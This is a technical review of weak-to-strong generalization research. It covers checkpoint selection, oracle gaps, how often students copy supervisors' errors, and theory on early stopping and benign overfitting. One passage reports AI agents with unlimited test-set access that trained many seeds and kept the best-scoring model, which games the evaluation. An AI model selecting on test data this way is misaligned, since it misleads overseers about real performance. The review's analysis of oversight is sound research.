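*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model on its own solutions to maths and coding problems. Training adjusts the probability the student gives to each successive word or symbol. The targets are the original student's probabilities, shifted by the difference between the predictions of two smaller models, such as one before and one after specialised training. Yu and colleagues ran their method and its main rival for 100 steps each, which suggests that they reported the final checkpoint, though they do not say so.

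They also plot benchmark scores over the whole of training, and their method is ahead throughout, so its lead does not depend on the step they chose, provided they used the same step for both methods. Publishing the full curve is a simple way to protect a comparison from doubts about the checkpoint, but it does not show which score on the curve a real supervisor would have obtained.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the student on its own answers to questions it probably knows and on the supervisor's labels for the rest. Training lasted two epochs with the default settings of OpenAI's public code, and the implementation details do not include a checkpoint rule. The defaults do not establish which rule was used either, because Burns and colleagues warn that the public code does not use exactly the same settings as their own paper.

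The missing rule matters because the margins are modest. Lang and colleagues compared their method with six others on each combination of three datasets and two supervisors. It beat its closest rival by 0.5 to 10.4 points of PGR, while the median oracle gap in the original language experiments was 10 points. Even applied equally to every method, an oracle would have favoured those whose accuracy falls furthest late in training.

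In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the supervisor answers each maths question ten times, and the student is trained on the questions where the supervisor's answers agree often enough. The trained student then answers the discarded questions, and its more consistent answers are added to the training data for a second stage. The description of the experimental settings doesn't include a rule for choosing checkpoints.

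Shi and colleagues tried several agreement thresholds and quote the "peak" PGR in their main figures. If they found the peak by test score, as the word suggests, they used ground truth to choose the threshold, much as an oracle uses it to choose a checkpoint. However, they also plot the results at the other thresholds, and the second stage generally does better than the first.

PGR makes small differences in accuracy look large. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their best student built on Llama 3 reached a PGR of 120.5%, meaning it beat the ceiling. Judging by the published scores, the supervisor and ceiling were only about 5.6 points of accuracy apart. The second stage added 22 points of PGR, which amounted to 1.2 points of accuracy, or 16 of the 1,319 test questions.

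Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents unlimited access to test scores and acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. This goes further than choosing which checkpoint to report, because the selected model also influences later models.

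| Work | Length of training | How the reported model was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 3 epochs | Weak-label early stopping, by AUROC |
| Yu and colleagues | 100 steps | Not stated; scores plotted throughout training |
| Lang and colleagues | 2 epochs | Not stated; default settings of OpenAI's code |
| Shi and colleagues | Not given with the main settings | No checkpoint rule in the main settings; peak result over several thresholds |
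| Wen and colleagues | Varied with the agent's method | Unlimited scoring on the test set |

The way a paper divides its data can hint at how it chose checkpoints, but seldom settles the question. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) splits each of two preference datasets into three sets of 4,000 examples, for ground-truth training, weak supervision and testing. There is no separate validation set, so choosing a checkpoint on held-out examples would have required either setting aside some of the training data or using the test set, while keeping the final checkpoint would have required neither.

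*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses 10,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The validation set could be used for early stopping with weak labels or for oracle selection with ground-truth labels.

### Papers that show scores during training

A few papers publish enough scores from within a run to show what a different stopping point would have changed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) contains a small-scale example. A weak model with 85.1% test accuracy labelled training sets of three sizes for a larger student network. At one of these sizes, the student reached almost perfect test accuracy while matching the weak labels only about 85% of the time. Further training increased its agreement with those labels but lowered its test accuracy. An oracle would have stopped near the peak, whereas a rule that rewarded agreement with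 the weak labels would have favoured continuing.

The decline is much smaller in *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which studies a related method that combines the outputs of a weaker and a stronger model during training, rather than using the weaker model just to supply labels. One experiment compares training both models with freezing the weaker one. The paper gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training.

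| Version | Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | MATH500 | 69.4% | 68.8% | 0.6 points |
| Trained together | GSM8K | 87.6% | 86.4% | 1.2 points |
| Weaker model frozen | MATH500 | 63.8% | 63.2% | 0.6 points |
| Weaker model frozen | GSM8K | 86.1% | 86.1% | 0 points |

These differences are in accuracy, and there is no ceiling from which to calculate PGR. They are small enough that luck could explain much of them. The 0.6-point difference on MATH500 is three questions. If any two of the five checkpoints differed in correctness on 10% of the problems, picking the highest-scoring of five equally good checkpoints would add about 1.2 points on average on MATH500 and about 0.7 on GSM8K, which has more questions. The observed 1.2 points on GSM8K is somewhat more than that, but it is still only 16 questions. Choosing the best checkpoint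 would not have changed the experiment's main finding on MATH500, because training the models together led by 5.6 points at both the best and the final checkpoint. On GSM8K, joint training led by 1.5 points at the best checkpoint but only 0.3 at the final one, so its apparent benefit there depends largely on which checkpoint one reports.

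## Does the student imitate its supervisor or exceed it?

A student can both imitate its supervisor and exceed it in the same run. It can repeat most of the supervisor's mistakes but correct the rest, which makes it more accurate than the supervisor. If it later repeats more of those mistakes, its accuracy falls back towards the supervisor's, and oracle selection would favour a checkpoint from before the fall. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure the student's agreement with the supervisor separately on the questions the supervisor got right and the ones it got wrong.

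### Accuracy and agreement

Take a task with yes-or-no questions, and let w be the supervisor's accuracy. Let c be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and e the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats. With only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong one is right, so:

student accuracy = wc + (1 − w)(1 − e)

student-supervisor agreement = wc + (1 − w)e

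Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling 80%. Two checkpoints from one run might look like this:

| Checkpoint | c | e | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Both checkpoints are more accurate than the supervisor, but they also repeat most of its errors. Out of every 100 questions, the supervisor answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. The early checkpoint corrects 16 of the 40 errors and gets 6 of the 60 wrong, so it is 10 points ahead. The late checkpoint gets only 3 of the 60 wrong but corrects only 8 errors, so it is 5 points ahead.

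The student's lead over its supervisor equals the share of questions on which they disagree, minus 2w(1 − c). For the early checkpoint, that is 22 − 12 = 10 points. The lead therefore can't exceed the share of questions on which they disagree. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive a more general relation, in which the expected difference in error between student and teacher depends on the misfit between their predictions.

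Anyone who knows the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and their agreement can work backwards to the share of errors repeated:

e = (agreement − accuracy + 1 − w) / 2(1 − w)

It follows that a student's accuracy is higher than its agreement only if it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

### Shared errors and copied errors

Some of the errors in e are ones the student would have made anyway, because the question is hard or because both models learned the same misconception in pretraining. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. The algebra holds for any pair of yes-or-no errors. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

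shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the supervisor is wrong on 40% of questions and the ceiling on 20%, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 8 questions in 100. The ceiling would then share a fifth of the supervisor's errors without having seen its labels. Real models' errors are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using one of their two methods for reading a model's judgement from its internal activations. At those values the ceiling would share 38% or 33% of the supervisor's errors. The share of the supervisor's errors that the ceiling also makes is therefore a better baseline for e than zero.

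*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this directly across 12 pairs of models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments. The ceiling is the same student model trained on correct labels. On test questions where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1%.

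Imitation also helped. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some things that training on ground truth did not bring out. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceilings 86.3%. A student that was right whenever either the supervisor or the ceiling was right would have scored 89.2%. The "ceiling" is therefore not strictly an upper limit, and an ideal student would copy its supervisor selectively.

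The students gained most on tasks where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes before weak-to-strong training. The correlation between the initial similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the raw correlation reflects that difference.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

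Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning had high agreement with their supervisors on all three families of tasks, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement above that accuracy means the student repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues call this inverse scaling, because the larger models were worse at matching the labels they were trained to match. The trend was strongest on questions the supervisor got wrong. It also held for cross-entropy, a measure of fit that accounts for the student's confidence. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because a larger network can represent more complicated patterns of error. Burns and colleagues point to earlier work on distillation, in which one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs. Researchers there also found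 that models had surprising difficulty matching each other.

On yes-or-no questions, a student that repeats fewer of its supervisor's errors is necessarily right more often on the questions the supervisor got wrong, so this finding is not fully independent of the accuracy results. In chess, a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. For a given chess supervisor, larger students agreed with it less, but they also had lower PGR, meaning they recovered a smaller share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what they could have reached with ground-truth training.

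Burns and colleagues say that larger students copied their supervisors less despite "not using early stopping", but the language runs did use it. This inconsistency probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the chess and reward-modelling runs show the same trend without early stopping.

The confidence loss further reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly by making students repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Because the tasks had yes-or-no answers, this means the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's errors.

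### Why some errors are easier to copy

In EleutherAI's framing, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, because they match the habits more closely. But pretraining biases the student more towards the truth than towards those habits. The student may learn the habits quickly if they are simple or familiar, but it may need a lot of data if they are strange to it.

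Burns and colleagues tested the two extremes with simple classifiers that took a mid-sized language model's internal features as input, using questions from SciQ, a science dataset. The supervisor received only some of the features. The student received all of the supervisor's features plus others, so it could reproduce any rule the supervisor had learned. The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

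When the supervisor's errors were this easy to imitate, the student barely improved on its supervisor and agreed with it at a rate well above the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and light regularisation.

The experiment at the other extreme used correct labels, with enough flipped at random to make them as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student was much more accurate than these labels. If a label is right 60% of the time whatever the question, the best guess at the label is always the true answer. A student with enough data will learn to give that answer, so it would be right every time while agreeing with only 60% of the labels.

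A third test combined systematic and random errors by adding random noise to the labels of one easily imitated supervisor. The student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the noise was added. It had averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically how this can happen for a linear student scored by squared error. It divides the supervisor's error into a part the student's features can express and a part they can't. In the main case analysed, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending only on which part is larger. The supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the student will exceed it. The exact result doesn't carry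 over to fine-tuning a whole language model, which isn't linear in the labels, but it matches what happened in the simple classifiers.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. Besides real weak labels, they tried flipping labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, on the questions where the ceiling model was least certain, and on those it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely across these sets.

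Students also learned the mistakes much sooner when the longest questions were mislabelled than when the labels came from a real weak supervisor, presumably because length is an easy feature to pick up. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues included the weak label in the prompt, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying it. They added a sentence to each question in which someone says they think the answer is correct or incorrect, always matching the weak label, and then asks for the student's opinion.

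| Training method | Usual PGR on these tasks | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The second figure averages tasks with very different outcomes, and on several of them the confidence loss still recovered a useful part of the gap. Plain fine-tuning recovered almost none of the gap. The student had the same knowledge as before, so its usual success must have depended partly on how hard its supervisor was to imitate.

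### What an oracle gap proves

If a checkpoint chosen by ground truth still beats the final one on fresh questions, a better model existed earlier in the run and further training made it worse. But the student did not necessarily lose accuracy by imitating its supervisor. Four invented runs, all with a 60% supervisor and an 80% ceiling, show why. The accuracies are true values, not estimates, so none of the differences are due to chance. An arrow marks a change from the best checkpoint to the final one.

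| What the student does | c | e | Accuracy | Agreement | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts copying late | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 70% → 65% | 78% → 89% | 5 points |
| Gets worse in general | 0.90 → 0.82 | 0.60 | 70% → 65% | 78% → 73% | 5 points |
| Copies very little | 0.95 | 0.45 | 79% | 75% | 0 points |
| Copies from the start | 0.98 | 0.96 | 60% | 97% | 0 points |

The first two runs have the same oracle gap. In one run, the student learns its supervisor's errors, so its agreement with the supervisor rises. In the other, agreement falls because the student loses abilities that both models had, as might happen if overly large training steps damage what it learned in pretraining. The confidence loss is a sensible remedy for the first problem, but there is little reason to expect it to fix the second.

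A gap near zero is harder to interpret because it can occur when a student copies very little or when it copies from the start. The student that copies very little loses nothing by training longer. Its e of 0.45 may look high, but a ceiling model with 80% accuracy and the same c would also share about 43% of the supervisor's errors. The student that copies from the start has no gap because it was never any better. Its low PGR would indicate a problem, but not whether the student had copied the supervisor or learned the task badly. A student that had learned the task badly, with c at 0.75 and e at 0.625, would also be right 60% of the time, but it would agree with the supervisor on only 70% of questions.

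Widely spaced checkpoints can hide an oracle gap. If a student learns an easy error within the first hundred steps and the experimenter first tests it at step 500, the peak has already passed and the measured gap may be zero. Burns and colleagues don't report oracle gaps for their experiment with the weak label in the prompt. A student that can read its supervisor's answer there could well belong in the last row.

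Even when the best checkpoint outperforms the final one, the gap between them doesn't measure imitation already present at the best checkpoint. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For pairs this far apart in size, stopping at the best checkpoint added only about 15 points. If the loss works mostly by preventing imitation, as the agreement results suggest, students trained without it were copying their supervisors a good deal even at their best checkpoint. The oracle checkpoint is the best model from its own training run, and a different training method could produce a much better one.

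Measuring e also requires ground truth, and more unlabelled data can't replace it. Li and Cai prove this with two possible worlds that have the same inputs, weak labels and students but different true answers. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other, and nobody could tell from the models' predictions which world they were in.

### Will future models find people easier to imitate?

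Burns and colleagues raise an objection to their own setup, which they call imitation saliency. Their students were pretrained on text written mostly by people, which did not teach them to predict a small model's mistakes. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. If it is trained on human labels, the easiest way to fit them may be to predict the human's answer instead of giving its own. Larger students might then copy their supervisors more, reversing the inverse scaling, and today's experiments would make weak-to-strong training look safer than it is.

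Research on simulated students offers some evidence, though mixed, about how well language models reproduce human error. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tests models told to act like a student with a particular misconception. A faithful simulation should respond more to feedback about that misconception than to feedback about a different one, but the models responded almost equally to both. They tended to solve the problem afresh, and the more capable models were less faithful. However, the paper measured capability by how readily a model changed its answer after uninformative feedback, not by an exam.

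Those models were only following a prompt, whereas the models in *HACHIMI-II* (2026) predict how a particular learner will respond, which makes the simulated errors more faithful. One example is a learner who finds the average speed of a journey by averaging two speeds. To predict that mistake, a model has to know the correct method and where this learner departs from it, so its own skill helps it imitate the learner. This is closer to what the objection describes, since weak-to-strong training rewards a student for predicting its supervisor's labels. But a weak-to-strong student isn't told to model anyone, so it has to discover that doing so is rewarded.

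Whether the student imitates its supervisor or exceeds it may depend on what else stands out in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to draw out a model's knowledge without labels or with labels only for easy questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This reduced performance more than changing a solution's punctuation or verb tense did. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because none of these methods trains on a weak supervisor's labels. But it shows that a person's opinion can be more prominent to a model than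 the truth, and the objection that a student may imitate its supervisor depends on that condition.

Direct tests with human supervisors are rare. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The people were right 60% of the time. A model reached 80% when given examples with correct labels, and also when given labels it had generated itself by looking for a consistent set. Examples labelled by people did not bring out the model's full ability. This could be imitation, but a simpler explanation is that the model may have had too little information to work out the task, since it had only 48 human-labelled examples and 53.8% of the labels were correct, barely more than chance. Measuring how often the model repeated the annotators' particular errors would help to decide between the two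 explanations.

Models may also share their supervisors' errors before any training takes place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend among 130 models.

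Work on newer models mostly agrees:

- *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average error correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 frontier models on two sets of questions. All 15 were wrong on about 3% of each set, which is 30 times and 6 times as often as those correlations would predict under a standard statistical model. Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of these cases.
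- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is more mixed. One cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90 across 62 tasks, but Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated with each other, at 0.12.

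Choosing a supervisor from another model family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues found lower error correlations across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. It was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them by one method, and 8.9% across and 8.4% within by the other. The two models' accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation between their errors.

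These findings suggest that when one model supervises another, the student may have less to gain as models become more alike. An oracle gap would not reveal this, because errors that both models acquired in pretraining are present at every checkpoint. The findings are much weaker evidence about human supervisors, because two models can share mistakes that are quite different from people's. In that case, a person's labels would contain more that is new to the student, but also more errors that it could learn.

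On balance, inverse scaling is weak evidence about models supervised by people. It comes from students that had little reason to know their supervisors' mistakes, and when Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial, plain fine-tuning stopped working. The missing experiment is to train strong models on labels from people with limited skill, such as the eight- and nine-year-olds that Burns and colleagues suggest, and track how many of those people's errors the models repeat from the start of training.

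## Why might a student surpass its supervisor early and copy it later?

A student learns some patterns in its labels faster than others. A strong or common pattern pushes the student's parameters in the same direction at almost every step, so the student learns it quickly, while irregular patterns take longer. If the supervisor's correct answers follow the patterns learned quickly and its mistakes follow those learned slowly, the student learns the task before it learns the mistakes. Stopping training at that point leaves the student more accurate than its labels, while further training teaches it to copy the mistakes.

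A student can also copy its supervisor early and surpass it later, as with the mislabelled long questions in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. Stopping early would then preserve the supervisor's errors and miss some of what the student would later have learned correctly.

### A model with two patterns

Suppose the student's prediction is a mixture of two uncorrelated patterns, A and B. The truth contains one unit of A and no B. The supervisor has the right amount of A but also half a unit of B, so its squared error is 0.5² = 0.25.

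The student starts with neither pattern and trains on the supervisor's predictions in very small steps. In each pattern, the gap between student and labels shrinks exponentially. Let it shrink at rate 1 for A and at rate 0.1 for B. At time t:

error against the truth = e^(−2t) + 0.25(1 − e^(−0.1t))²

mismatch with the weak labels = e^(−2t) + 0.25e^(−0.2t)

| Time | Share of A learned | Share of the supervisor's B learned | Error against the truth | Mismatch with the weak labels |
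|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.138 | 0.340 |
| 2.7 | 93% | 24% | 0.019 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 99% | 39% | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 0.247 | 0.000 |

The student's error is lowest at about t = 2.7, where it is less than a tenth of the supervisor's. It then climbs back towards 0.25 as the student becomes a copy of the supervisor. The student's mismatch with the weak labels falls throughout, so comparing the two models on new examples would never indicate that training should stop.

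The best time also depends on how wrong the supervisor is. If the supervisor had added only a tenth of a unit of B, the best time would be about 4.2.

### A good checkpoint may exist without being findable

Now suppose that B is part of the truth, which contains one unit of A and half a unit of B. The supervisor is then perfect. Its labels are the same as before, so the training run is the same at every step. But the last column of the table gives the student's error, and the best checkpoint is the final one. Stopping at 2.7 would leave an error of 0.150 that more training would have removed.

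As with Li and Cai's pair of worlds, a supervisor cannot distinguish these two cases using the weak labels or the student's behaviour, and so cannot know when to stop training.

A theorem that gives a successful stopping time proves that some step of the run has low error. A supervisor without ground truth can use the theorem to find that checkpoint only if the formula for the stopping time depends on things the supervisor can know, such as the sizes of the models, the number of weak labels or the statistics of unlabelled inputs. Deriving such a formula requires an assumption that rules out one of the two cases, such as the assumption that the truth lies in the fast patterns. The assumption may be sensible, but the supervisor can't confirm it from the weak labels.

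### Early stopping as a spectral cutoff

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to infinitely many patterns, using a set-up that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both models are *random-feature networks*, in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only how the network combines that layer's outputs. A model's strength is its number of random features. The supervisor has learned the truth as well as its limited size allows, and the student has infinitely many features.

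The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the patterns are functions ordered by degree. Degree 1 is linear, degree 2 is quadratic, and higher degrees vary more finely. Learning a degree-k pattern takes time that grows like d^(k+1), so with 100 dimensions, degree 4 takes roughly 10,000 times as long as degree 2. A student that stops between those times has copied nearly all of the supervisor's degree-2 component and hardly any of its degree-4 component. This dependence of what the student copies on training time is called a *spectral cutoff*.

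Early stopping has a limit, however. Suppose the supervisor's random features capture, on average, a share 1 − q of a pattern. The supervisor's squared error on that pattern is q, which splits into two parts:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The q² comes from the missing share of the pattern. The q(1 − q) is random error from the particular features the supervisor happened to have. By stopping early, the student can avoid most of the random error, but it can't restore what the labels lack, so its error is at least q². If q differs between patterns, the average of q² is still at least the square of the average q. On a scale where predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1, this gives

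student error ≥ (supervisor error)²

A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01, and a supervisor with an error of 0.5 can't produce one with an error below 0.25. The bound holds for every target and every stopping time.

For a target of a single degree, Oliveira and Paquette give a stopping time that reaches this limit, up to a constant factor:

T = (log m + log(1 / supervisor error)) / (learning speed of the target's degree)

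Here m is the supervisor's number of features. The formula uses two things a real supervisor wouldn't know, the supervisor's true error and the degree of the target. A rough guess at the error does little harm, because only its logarithm matters. A wrong degree is much more costly. Take a degree-2 target and a supervisor with d⁵ features, whose error is of order d⁻³:

| Stopping time suited to | Order of the student's error |
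|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 1 (the student has not learned the target) |
| Degree 2 | d⁻⁶ (the square of the supervisor's error) |
| Degree 4 | d⁻⁵ |
| Degree 6 | d⁻³ (no better than the supervisor) |

Degrees 3 and 5 are missing because networks of this type do not learn odd degrees above 1.

Finding the optimal checkpoint therefore requires knowing the target's degree, but it may be possible to find a good one without it. The supervisor's remaining error sits near the edge of its capacity, which depends on m. If the supervisor has enough features to learn every component of the truth, a student stopped anywhere after the target's highest degree and before that edge beats the supervisor by a power of d. In the example, someone who knew only m could stop at degree 4 and get most of the benefit. The target's degree still affects the exact stopping time, but by a factor of less than two. This person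 would have to assume that the truth contains nothing beyond the supervisor's capacity.

### Targets that need two stopping times

Real tasks probably mix simple and complicated patterns, and a single stopping time may not suit them all. Oliveira and Paquette analyse a target that is almost entirely degree 2, with a degree-4 component of size d⁻⁵ in its contribution to squared error. The supervisor again has d⁵ features and an error of order d⁻³. If the target were either component alone, the student's error could fall to the order of the supervisor's error squared. Squaring the supervisor's error on the mixture would give d⁻⁶, but the best possible student reaches only d⁻⁵. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 component, it has also copied the supervisor's degree-4 errors about the main component.

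The student improves less if the supervisor lacks the capacity to learn one component of the target. If the supervisor has d³ features and the target has a degree-4 component of size 1/d, the supervisor makes errors of order 1/d on the main component. It also misses nearly all of the degree-4 component, which adds another error of order 1/d. Early stopping can remove most of the error on the main component, but the missing component keeps the student's error at order 1/d or above no matter when training stops. A small supervisor error therefore doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

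These results assume that both models train on unlimited data. The results about particular degrees also assume that the random networks behave like a simpler Gaussian model. Simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions closely follow the predicted curves. The lower bound has firmer support because Medvedev and colleagues proved it for the random networks themselves.

### Students that learn new features

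Fine-tuning usually changes both a model's internal features and how it combines them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a small student in which both change. Each example has two patches with signals about the true answer and one patch of random noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The supervisor is a linear model, which can't use the hard signals because each appears in a positive and a negative form that cancel out. The supervisor therefore guesses on examples that contain only hard signals.

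The student can still learn the hard signals from examples that contain one easy signal and one hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these examples correctly, so the hard signal is paired with a correct label.

When weak labels are abundant, at some step early in training the student answers every training example correctly, including those the supervisor mislabelled, and makes almost no errors on new examples. The proof covers this early success but not the later decline, which appears in simulations. The suggested explanation for the decline is that correctly labelled examples cause little further adjustment once the student fits them, so the mislabelled hard examples dominate and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals.

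The time limit in the theorem depends on the step size, the size of the student, and the frequency and strength of the easy signals, but not on which labels are wrong. A supervisor might estimate the easy signals from the weak labels, which are nearly always right when an easy signal is present. But the theorem gives the time only up to an unspecified constant and does not establish how long the student stays accurate afterwards, so it is much closer to an existence result than to a usable rule.

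When labels are scarce, early stopping isn't strictly necessary. The student trains until it fits every weak label, largely by memorising each example's noise patch. That noise never recurs, so the memorised mistakes need not affect predictions on new examples. In a simulation, the fully trained student beat its supervisor with 2,000 weak labels but not with 75. The number of labels needed depends on the frequency and strength of the hard signals, which the supervisor cannot detect.

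More weak labels can therefore make the final checkpoint worse. In an experiment with altered images of handwritten digits, the student trained for 300 epochs on between 500 and 2,500 weak labels:

| Weak labels | Student's accuracy minus supervisor's |
|---|---|
| 500 | −1.4 points |
| 1,000 | +2.4 points |
| 1,500 | +2.0 points |
| 2,000 | +0.8 points |
| 2,500 | +0.7 points |

Each figure averages only five runs, and the students' scores had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points, so the decline at the larger sizes is suggestive at most.

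### Limited data can do the work of early stopping

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* removes early stopping. In its simplest case, supervisor and student are identical linear models with p coefficients. Each uses the smallest-norm coefficients that fit its labels exactly, the solution gradient descent from zero would reach. The supervisor trains on noisy true labels and the student on m weak labels.

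With p or more weak labels, only the supervisor's coefficients fit, so the student copies them exactly. With fewer, the student keeps only the part of those coefficients that its examples cover, and it is more likely to keep directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the supervisor's noise matters most in the other directions, the student loses more noise than signal.

The theory assumes Gaussian inputs whose variance falls across directions as a power law. If the exponent is between 1 and 2, the student beats its supervisor whenever m is a fixed proportion of p below 1, once p is large. If the exponent is between 2 and about 2.4, the student also needs a minimum number of weak labels. In one case with 400 coefficients and an exponent of 2.2, that minimum was 34 in theory and 38 in simulations. With noisier true labels, the simulated student beat its supervisor with one or two weak labels,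 did worse than it with 3 to 29, and beat it again with more.

A supervisor could estimate the decay from unlabelled inputs, and for the gentler decay that is all it needs to know. For the steeper decay, the threshold also depends on the noise in the supervisor's training labels. The formulas don't depend on any particular truth, because the theory averages over truths pointing in every direction. The result therefore holds on average across tasks, and a student could still do worse than its supervisor on a given task.

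The second case gives the student more random features than the supervisor and assumes that the true function depends only on the high-variance inputs. Suppose 20 of 400 inputs have high variance, the supervisor has 16 random features, and the student has 320. The paper's formulas imply that the student surpasses the supervisor with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, and again with more than about 650. It has too few labels to copy the supervisor in the lower range, and too few features to do so in the upper range. If the labels and the student's features each outnumber the 400 inputs, the student again copies the supervisor.

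This helps to explain why Oliveira and Paquette need early stopping. Their student has unlimited features and data, so only early stopping can keep it from copying its supervisor. Language models are less clear-cut, but reward modelling in the original experiments resembled the unlimited-data case in that the students saw each comparison only once. Their accuracy could still fall late in training, as this theory would predict. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* also cites language model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding weak labels beyond a certain point drove the student's advantage towards zero.

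### Fitting every wrong label and still succeeding

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) goes further, with a supervisor that is barely better than a coin toss and a student that fits all of the supervisor's labels exactly. The student could represent the supervisor perfectly, because its features include all of the supervisor's. Yet as the number of weak labels grows, the student's accuracy on new examples rises from chance to nearly 100%.

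A student can fit faulty labels perfectly and still perform well on new examples, which is called *benign overfitting*. This is possible because the weak labels contain a little information about the truth, and the student's features emphasise the true direction more than the supervisor's do. The student also has many more features than examples, so it can fit the individual errors in ways that hardly affect new predictions.

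A near-perfect student with a near-random supervisor only appears to contradict the quadratic bound, partly because the two results measure success differently. The bound uses squared error, which penalises a prediction that has the right sign but is too small, whereas a yes-or-no answer needs only the right sign.

Wu and Sahai's setting has no stopping time or penalty to choose, but they assume that inputs are Gaussian, that a few directions have much higher variance than the rest, and that the true answer depends on only one of those few. The number of weak labels needed depends on how strongly the student's features favour the true direction. A supervisor couldn't check this from the training results, because the student fits every weak label whether it has learned the task or is still guessing.

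### How strongly to restrain the student

Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, which, like early stopping, suppresses the patterns that a model learns slowly. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how fast the errors of supervisor and student fall as the number of true labels, n, grows. They assume that the variance of the features and the components of the truth both follow power laws. The truth is "smooth" if it lies mostly in the high-variance patterns and "rough" if more of it lies in the others.

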